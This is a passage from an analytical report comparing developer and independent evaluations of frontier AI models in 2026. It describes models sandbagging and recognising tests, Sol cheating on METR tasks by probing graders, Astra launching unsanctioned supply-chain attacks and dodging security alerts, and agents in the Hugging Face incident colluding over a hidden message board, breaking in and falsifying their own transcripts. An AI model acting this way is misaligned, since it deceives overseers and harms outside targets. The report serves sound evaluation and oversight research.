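Fine-tuning on the dangerous task could remove this sort of targeted sandbagging, but only if the model also holds back on the training tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty works. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the rest. The model might be sandbagging on just one of the test tasks, and then the training would never penalise it. Human examples may also be a poor guide to what a model can do. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as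 often as people did, so a model trained to copy people might do worse than it would with its own methods. A model might also notice that it didn't write the example answers, imitate them during training, and go back to underperforming when it writes its own.

Redwood Research thought at the time that models weren't capable of targeted sandbagging, which would have made prompting a helpful-only model enough. That view is harder to defend now. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can sandbag undetected when testers push it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that someone who sees only the model's actions would struggle to tell deliberate failure from inability. Transformer, an AI news publication, quotes the card on covert sandbagging: "we would likely be unable to catch it".

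These results show that Astra can sandbag when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is very worried that it already sandbags on safety-related tasks it doesn't like, but nobody has shown that it does.

Testers can look for indirect signs of sandbagging. Redwood Research suggests checking whether a model scores well below the trend set by earlier models, or fails easy questions while passing hard ones. A model that underperforms on only a few tasks should stand out, while training is likely to remove the habit from one that underperforms on many. A developer can make these checks more thoroughly than an outsider because it has the earlier checkpoints. Neither can learn much from them on an unfamiliar task, such as manipulating the model's own internal activity, because nobody knows what score to expect.

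Regulators can also allow for some error. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as Apollo Research (2026) describes it, developers must use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging. They must also build a safety margin into their decisions about which risks are acceptable.

### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

Apollo Research tests for sandbagging by comparing a model's accuracy with and without a reason to underperform. To create that reason, it puts the model in a situation implying that a high score might lead the developer to remove the ability or block the model's release. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 did sandbag to avoid losing capabilities.

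GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that didn't sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on any of these tasks. It got everything right on two versions of a question-and-answer test, with or without an incentive to do badly. On another test, where it had a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%.

The model's reasoning traces made this less reassuring. On the test where it scored 99.6%, 52% of the samples with an incentive to sandbag contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with 0% of the samples without the incentive. In some traces, the model called the task a sandbagging or deception test. It may have answered correctly because it recognised the test.

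The high scores still prove that GPT-5.5 can answer the questions. They are also some evidence, though weaker, about whether it would sandbag elsewhere. If the two percentages cover the same samples, 48% of the samples had no marked signs of suspicion. Even if all the wrong answers were in that 48%, the model answered at least 99.2% of those samples correctly. It could have been suspicious without writing it down, but that is a more specific worry than the one the 52% figure raises by itself.

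Apollo's results for the next model show why suspicion is hard to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Apollo warned that Sol might be less aware of tests, or its awareness might just be less visible. On one of the sandbagging tests, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. (OpenAI's system cards give rates for GPT-5.5 of 22.1%, 43% and 27.7%, apparently from different tests and settings, so readers shouldn't compare the figures across cards.)

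OpenAI could have run the same tests and faced the same doubts. Apollo's access to the traces mattered more to readers than its independence, because without that access readers would have seen only the near-perfect scores.

### Capability claims

When two testers disagree about a capability, the higher valid score is better evidence of what the model can do, whoever obtained it. If both report that the model lacks the capability, the developer's report is usually stronger evidence, provided the developer used its advantages in elicitation and was candid about what it found.

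The developer can also write tests that nobody else could. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI describes testing whether models could fix 41 real bugs from its own research experiments and diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. On the 20 problems, the best of the three models it compared scored only 5.8%.

But a developer can have the best test problems and still not try very hard to get its models to solve them. OpenAI scored a single attempt at each problem, so the low scores don't show how well the models would do with several. On the UK institute's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate was 66.7% with one attempt and 90.5% with five, though both figures have wide margins of error.

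The outsider's absence claim would be better evidence if the developer had run only standard prompts, or if the outsider had similar access and knew the subject better. An outsider can also be useful without matching the developer. For misuse by people, Redwood Research compares the testers with the likely attackers. It imagines a *red team* (people who play the part of attackers) of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely lone terrorists and probably be more skilled. If this team missed something the developer would find, that would still be good evidence that lone attackers wouldn't find it either. The argument doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because no team can represent everyone who might later improve on its methods.

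### Safeguard claims

Outsiders usually have the better evidence that a safeguard can fail. Finding a flaw takes ingenuity more than privileged access, and outsiders have no launch that finding one would delay. The UK institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated attacks and reduced the success rate of its best one to 0%. That result covered only an attack OpenAI already knew, and the institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing.

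The institute had help that a criminal wouldn't get. It could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and it saw immediately whether a classifier had flagged an attempt. Its jailbreaks were real, but an ordinary attacker may need longer to find them.

Neither source can offer much evidence that a safeguard will resist every attack. The institute expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find similar jailbreaks. The developer can better measure how often its safeguards work against familiar kinds of misuse, because it can draw on real traffic. OpenAI reports that its monitoring caught 80.6% of the cyber cases in a deliberately difficult set drawn partly from real use.

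An outside test is less useful if it covers the wrong version of the safeguards. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's protections after the institute's six-hour jailbreak, but the version it then supplied had a configuration problem. The institute therefore couldn't verify that the final protections worked, and readers have only OpenAI's evidence on that point.

### Propensity claims

One well-documented incident can establish that a model sometimes misbehaves. To estimate how often, testers need many examples of realistic work, and developers have far more of these than outside testers do. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's records and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them in a simulation. Its automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

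Outside testers usually have to invent scenarios, which a model may recognise as tests. Apollo had three days to test Astra, which voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Given this level of awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment or misalignment.

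OpenAI's simulation had the same problem to a lesser extent. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That makes the improvement more credible, but the comparison misses any misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitor failed to recognise.

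A steep fall in misbehaviour can also have a worrying explanation. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer, thought the drop from high rates in Sol to nearly zero in Astra on particular tests suggested that OpenAI had patched specific problems without fixing their cause. METR had earlier warned that better-behaved models might have learned to avoid detection, partly because a model at OpenAI had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI amended the system card to state that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

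The developer's records matter more than its skill at elicitation when the question is what a model would choose to do. As Hubinger points out, fine-tuning a model on a task shows whether it can do the task, not whether it would choose to. An outsider who could read the same records would probably provide better evidence than the developer, because it would have less reason to interpret the model's behaviour charitably.

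### Claims about the company's conduct

A developer holds nearly all the evidence about how it trained a model, where it uses the model internally and whether its monitoring works, while an outsider with access only to the model has almost none. For instance, OpenAI states that it paused internal work with Astra that didn't comply with its new safeguards until it could make the work comply. An outsider with the company's records could check that claim.

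The outsider's account would then be the better evidence, unless the company chose which records to show or staff were afraid to explain them.

Even a candid developer may not know everything its models have done. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage in a simulated version of its own systems, the model sometimes avoided triggering the highest-priority alert, which pages the security team. A company that honestly reports no serious incidents is relying on a detector that can miss them, so its *s* is less than 1. An outsider who reviews only the alerts will miss the same incidents.

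### Who should design which tests

Public bodies have to decide who should design a test before anyone has results to compare. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose eight criteria. Four concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary subject expertise is
- whether the work requires classified information
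- how urgently anyone needs the test
- how strong the designer's incentives are to prevent the harm

The others concern the method:

- how much access to the model the designer needs
- what the test costs to develop
- what technical skills it requires
- how easily someone else can verify that it works

Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who is capable of designing the test, and then which of those candidates is most suitable. A suitable designer should be quick, efficient, and as independent as the seriousness of the risk requires. If the designer's interests conflict with the public's, the researchers ask whether a public body would notice if the test didn't work, and how long that would take.

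They favour government institutes for testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon, since designing the test may require classified information and extensive access to the model. They recommend that governments fund several outside groups to study whether a model helps people use unclassified biological information, and possibly also require companies to develop tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for testing cyber misuse with black-box attacks, which need little access to the model.

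The memo doesn't weight its criteria, so two officials could apply them to the same test and choose different designers. It also covers who should design a test, which doesn't necessarily settle who should run it. But its question about verification is useful, because a designer's conflict of interest does less harm when others can detect a bad test.

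## What inside and outside tests found on the same models

Developers and outsiders have both published test results on several recent models. The outsiders often found something that the developer's report had missed or got wrong, but they sometimes had to rely on the developer to reach a conclusion.

### GPT-5.5 and its safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and rated its hacking ability High, one level below Critical, the top level in its risk framework. The company relied on safeguards to keep ordinary customers from using that ability in the most dangerous ways. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart a checkpoint representative of the launch version and another that refused fewer hacking requests.

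The outside results on capability broadly agreed with OpenAI's. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, the model completed 14 of 15 attack scenarios at least once in 16 attempts. In tests by Irregular, a security company that tests models for the large developers, it completed 7 of 11 long scenarios, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4. The American centre's experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they tested the model by hand.

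None of the outside tests could rule out Critical ability. The institute's simulated company network lacked the defensive tools that many real networks have. The model failed on a separate simulation of an industrial control system, but its performance on the institute's tests was still rising at the largest token budgets. In a more open-ended test by OpenAI, GPT-5.5 spent days looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. It found some promising flaws but never turned one into a complete working attack, which OpenAI counted as evidence against a Critical rating. The outside tests helped establish what the model could do, but the claim that it lacked Critical ability rested mainly on OpenAI's own tests.

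The safeguard tests are a clearer case of an outside tester finding a problem. The institute found the six-hour jailbreak, but it couldn't verify OpenAI's fixes because of the configuration problem.

OpenAI did have other evidence, from campaigns in which outside experts attacked the safeguards. It reports that the launch version blocked every verified serious jailbreak from those campaigns. This suggests that OpenAI fixed the flaws those experts found, but it is much weaker evidence about flaws they missed. OpenAI's system card also doesn't state that the launch version stopped the institute's jailbreak.

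Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Outside experts contributed evidence, but readers learned of their results through OpenAI. Six hours of expert work had been enough to break the earlier version, so even a short retest of the right configuration would have been informative. The institute later found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, which makes it less likely that GPT-5.5's final safeguards would have withstood a second attempt.

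### Time horizons for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR reviewed GPT-5.4's runs for exploits, which cut the model's time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. That made the model look less capable, and so less dangerous. A tester that wanted an alarming result would have had a reason to skip the review.

METR couldn't get a usable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, even after reviewing the runs. Access wasn't the main problem, since OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, raw reasoning traces and a guide to setting up its Codex harness. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. It had earlier given METR a checklist of assurances for GPT-5.

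METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same general-purpose harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon at 50% reliability depended on how it scored these runs:

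| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Discarding the run avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about Sol's limits. That is why the interval in the middle row reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the two higher estimates are far above the range METR tested directly.

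METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its independent judgement relied partly on the developer's evidence. Cheating can inflate benchmark scores too, so the value of OpenAI's figures depends on how carefully someone checked the runs behind them.

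OpenAI also made a stronger claim than the one METR supported. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts Sol below the High threshold for self-improvement, which OpenAI had defined for GPT-5.5 as the level of a capable mid-career research engineer. METR ruled out only the Critical level above it. Someone told only that METR agreed with OpenAI about the risk might assume that METR had also confirmed Sol was below High.

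The two sources agreed more closely on Sol's behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, and it could estimate how often because it had records of real work. Transformer reports that in about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, Sol did something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. METR's tests show that Sol cheats on difficult benchmark tasks, but they can't show how often it cheats in ordinary work. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and the prompts in its harness can affect how often a model cheats.

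### Anthropic's report on automated research

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic based this argument mainly on a survey of 16 staff about their use of Opus 4.6. METR reviewed this part of the report with access to some unpublished material from Anthropic.

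METR concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support the claim. It objected to the sample size, Anthropic's framing of the survey, and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a "no", and one person was about 6% of the 16 surveyed. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of the staff and had all answered "no" to a question, up to about 17% of all staff might still have answered "yes" (the upper end of a 95% interval).

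A larger sample would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't show whether people can judge how much a model helps them. METR's earlier research found that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answers put the gain in the value of their work from AI tools at 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts those estimates.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. The argument was about models that fully automate research, but a model could speed up AI research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it could do that. A better survey about full automation wouldn't have addressed this.

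METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report. By its review in May, METR also had its own evaluations of the model, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. This additional evidence settled the question, rather than Anthropic's survey or METR's review of the survey. The lack of public reports was evidence only because customers had been using the model for about three months, so it couldn't have informed a decision to release the model.

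METR wrote a second review to cover the revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It advised readers to use its original review, which judged the report as first written. If Anthropic had corrected the report before anyone saw that review, readers would have had a better report but no record of how weak the original evidence was.

This review was more like an auditor checking a company specialist's work than a test of a model. Anthropic's greater skill at eliciting Opus 4.6's capabilities hardly mattered, because METR didn't need that skill to notice a miscounted answer or a missing step in an argument.

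### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal alignment tests on each other's public models, and both published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models for the other's tests.

Few outside testers have as much skill as a rival laboratory. But neither company had the other's training records or long experience with the models. Each company's tests might also have favoured its own models, since developers use their own tests to find and fix problems in their models.

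Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, but judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy and resisted jailbreaks less well than o3.

Unlike most outside testers, rival developers have an interest in finding fault with each other's models. Anthropic's favourable verdict on o3 therefore deserves extra weight. Its criticisms of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 deserve a little less weight, although Anthropic had a reason to be fair, since OpenAI was about to publish its own findings about Claude.

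By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it said was better at resisting misuse, among other things. The exchange gave readers a skilled outsider's evidence about the older models, but they had to rely on OpenAI for the claim that the new one had improved. Similarly, the outsider that tested GPT-5.5's safeguards examined a version that OpenAI then replaced.

### GPT-6 Astra and attacks outside its instructions

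OpenAI and the outside tester ranked GPT-6 Astra and Sol in opposite orders. In its system card of September 3, 2026, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence included a simulation of staff coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol.

On September 28, the UK institute (AISI) published its own simulation, which found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. (In a supply-chain attack, someone gets into other people's systems by tampering with software they install.) TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that a pre-release version completed an attack on targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the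 filters that block dangerous hacking requests.

Astra therefore looked better than Sol in OpenAI's test but completed forbidden attacks more than four times as often in the institute's. Both results could be correct, because a model can become better behaved on average and still get worse in a rare kind of task. Attacking something would probably have been little help in most of OpenAI's coding tasks, but it could help in the institute's test.

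The institute's figure may also partly reflect skill. Suppose, hypothetically, that both models attempted a forbidden attack in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeded in a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them. The completion rates would be 6% and almost 30%, even though the models were equally willing to break the rules. Separating willingness from skill would require a count of failed attempts. Astra would be more dangerous to a target whether the difference came from willingness or skill.

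Switching off the classifiers was appropriate for testing how the model itself behaves, but it means 29.2% isn't an estimate of what ordinary customers would see. The setting is still plausible, because developers also turn these filters off in their own hacking evaluations. OpenAI had done so in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The outside tester's methods had flaws too. In an earlier hacking test with the classifiers off, the institute gave agents live internet access to make their working conditions closer to a human attacker's. According to OpenAI, Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. The agents' instructions hadn't explained how they could and couldn't use the internet, and the institute said this may have contributed. Unclear instructions can make a model look less obedient than it is.

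OpenAI published a more alarming result on Astra's hacking ability than the outside tester, Irregular, did. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI gave Astra a perfect score on a public exploitation benchmark and credited it with finding previously unknown, exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems by itself. OpenAI rated the model Critical. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, up from 34 for Sol, but none at the hardest level. This is compatible with OpenAI's rating, but someone who had seen only Irregular's test might have rated Astra's ability lower.

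OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol still rests mainly on its own tests. The institute's result is a good reason not to extend that claim to hacking tasks. But OpenAI's sample was much larger, so there is also good reason not to assume that Astra behaves as badly in everyday coding as it does in those tasks.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI investigated and published its own report after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. It also let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research work on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

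The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but some noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages and used part of it as a message board.

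Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the automatic scorer worked, rather than the answers to their tasks. They expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check.

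Outside tests of a finished model would have missed most of this. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on Sol. OpenAI didn't intend to release the research model, so outsiders testing its products wouldn't have received it. Much of the behaviour also depended on large numbers of agents working together. Some agents ruined their own chances of completing a task to run an experiment for the group, which a test of one agent at a time couldn't reveal.

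The reasoning traces showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, partly because they thought it would help the others. The investigators also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The cases they found were small and obvious trials, but they show that a model had learned to alter transcripts, which matters to anyone who uses them as evidence.

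The investigators understood more as they got more records. On their first visit they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. Some of these overlapped with the earlier set, so the total was about 1,300. On that last visit they learned that a name they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was that of an agent, one of the main organisers.

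They could also check how complete the larger collection was by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. An outsider who receives only a company's summary cannot make this check.

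Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, from June 26 to July 13, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They agreed to answer seven questions, most of them similar to ones METR had proposed for such investigations. The questions didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned remedies would help. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves, and OpenAI told them it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.

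The three investigators had six days to examine more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free access to Sol. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. Since Sol had taken part in the attack, the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they found no instance of this.

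OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, and it limited the published report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than 100. The investigators say that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed some emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

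Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study", citing the short time on site and the reliance on AI. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. OpenAI has since agreed to longer assessments by METR and three other organisations.

The incident also bears on METR's earlier evaluation of Sol, published on June 26. The misconduct that OpenAI disclosed had reassured METR, because it suggested that the company would also detect something worse. OpenAI later identified that same day as the first time one of its models had gained administrator access to the shared package store. It also said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. These dates show how little an outsider can infer about a company's monitoring from the incidents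 it chooses to share, although they don't show when OpenAI's staff noticed, and METR had in mind more extreme behaviour, such as systematically seeking power. METR had itself warned that nobody without deep access to the company's internal systems could check whether models were learning to evade the monitoring.

The investigation's conclusions rested almost entirely on OpenAI's records, which outside investigators interpreted. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. Readers still had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the incidents outside the agreed dates and of how well its remedies worked.

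### The limits of comparing these cases

None of these cases is a controlled comparison of inside and outside testing, in which two teams would get the same checkpoint, tasks and budget, and each would record its results before seeing the other's. The outside testers usually had less time, tested a different version or asked a different question. So when OpenAI and the institute disagree about Astra, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from who ran the test.

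The cases also aren't a representative sample, because most of them required the developer's permission. Companies cooperated in all seven of the reviews and investigations that METR lists alongside its evaluations of models. A developer that expects an embarrassing result has a reason to refuse access. Developers have also often had some control over what outsiders publish, so the published findings may be milder than the unpublished ones.

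Other kinds of selection make outsiders look better. Developers test first and fix many of the faults they find, so outsiders test a model after the easier problems are gone. If OpenAI's staff had found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak a week earlier, they could have blocked it, and the institute might have had nothing to report. Commentators also have little reason to write about an outside test that matches the developer's results, so in the best-known cases the outsider tends to have found something new.

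We therefore can't use the cases to estimate how often outsiders catch what developers miss, or the reverse, only to establish what can happen. The institute's jailbreak shows that outsiders can find a serious flaw in safeguards shortly before a launch, and METR's trouble with Sol shows that independence and good access don't guarantee a usable measurement.

A better comparison would use models whose abilities researchers already knew, as in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging experiments. A developer's evaluation team and an outside organisation could both test the models without being told those abilities, and researchers could count how many each team found. They could then give the outside team more access and measure how much that narrowed the gap between the two teams' results.

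## Giving outside testers the developer's access

If outside testers miss dangerous capabilities because they lack the developer's tools, the developer could lend them those tools. The test would still be independent as long as the outside testers designed, ran and interpreted it.

Testers have wanted the developer's level of access since at least 2023, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began, tested GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement that ARC would have to test the final version of the model, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities. METR added that it did not yet have formal arrangements committing companies to give access.

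### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three standard levels of access, so that developers, testers and regulators could be clear about what a tester had received. Each level specifies the kind of access a tester gets to the model and how much information they get about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
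| AL1 | Black-box: send questions and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to the internals, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a launch that depends on the result |

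The information given to outside testers can cover the training data, how the company has set up the model for its users, its internal test results and its safeguards. Time matters as well, because a tester with white-box access for three days might learn less than one with black-box access for a month. Outside testers currently get anything from no time before release to more than 20 business days.

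Black-box access can remove more of the developer's advantage than its name suggests. Under Charnock and colleagues' definition, a black-box tester may still be able to question a helpful-only model with the filters off and read its reasoning traces. That would solve the problem of refusals and could expose a model that was deliberately underperforming. Many outside testers get far less access than this, so readers can't judge a test's quality just from knowing it was "black-box".

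Grey-box access mostly makes measurements more precise. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a one-word question 2% of the time. A black-box tester who asks 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing the right answer, while a grey-box tester can read the 2% from a single query. (This helps less when the model reasons at length before answering, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it happens to produce.)

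White-box access lets testers fine-tune the model. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging experiments, training on a single example brought out an ability that 160 hours of work without training had not. Testers can also use the network's internal activity to attack the model more effectively than with questions alone.

The extra information would give outside testers some of the developer's knowledge, such as which harness suits the model and which questions it has already seen. If they know whether the developer's score came from a fine-tuned version, they can compare it fairly with their own. More time and context should also reduce false alarms, because testers can investigate a surprising result and rerun the test.

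Testers given any of the three levels of access may still lack computing power or long experience with the model. Charnock and colleagues based the levels on existing research and discussions with experts, not on an experiment, so we don't know how much of the developer's elicitation advantage each level would remove.

### What the EU asks for

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time. Appropriate access may mean best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes", but the Code doesn't describe concretely what any of these would involve.

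Charnock and colleagues think the three standards correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If they are right, black-box access with minimal information currently counts as best practice, and a developer could satisfy the Code for some models without letting outsiders fine-tune them. They think the standards may change.

The Code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when, for the risk in question, the new model is about as safe as a suitable model that has already been assessed, or safer. The second is when the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough but failed to appoint any. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

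Both exceptions could weaken the remedy. The developer initially judges whether its new model is as safe as the old one, probably using its own tests. And because few organisations can do this work, a developer that offered unattractive terms might find none willing to do it.

### The case for deep access

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for giving outsiders access to much more than the model. Companies make safety claims that the public can't check, and publishing all the evidence wouldn't fix this, because much of it is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret. Other industries deal with this by letting auditors see confidential material and publish their conclusions. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their networks.

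The paper therefore proposes that AI auditors should be able to interview staff and see model internals, training processes, and records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions. How much they see would depend on what they were vouching for. The audit would cover the whole company because a model can do harm without reaching a customer, as OpenAI's unreleased research model did at Hugging Face.

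The proposal has four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice. The paper recommends it as a baseline for developers of advanced models.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information and less reliance on what the company says. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about something important.

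Even an auditor with unusually good access still has to trust the company to some extent, because the company could provide every checkpoint the auditor asked for and leave out one the auditor didn't know existed.

The paper suggests protecting secrets by showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also suggests using AI to summarise material that the company can't share directly. But AI can leave out important data, as the agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack did.

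The paper also proposes requiring auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold and to withdraw the findings when those conditions change. A finding about one checkpoint wouldn't automatically apply to the next.

The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another organisation that tests AI models. Such organisations would benefit if developers adopted the proposal. But readers don't have to trust them to accept the argument, because it applies just as well to any other competent auditor.

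### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a company with access to its internal systems but remains employed by an outside organisation. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026) reports that he wanted them to verify that the company followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models' alignment during training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day that "employee-like access is a great idea, and we will do the same".

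Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

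NDTV reports that METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, while UA.News says Anthropic may remove the same three categories from METR's reports. The difference matters because evaluators can take information they have seen into account, even if they can't publish it.

Most of Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, is on the lowest of the three tiers that Anthropic is developing. It needs permission to publish, though Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more access and freedom after the review. Evaluators on the middle tier could publish without approval, subject to redactions that they could challenge in public.

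### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms in detail. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
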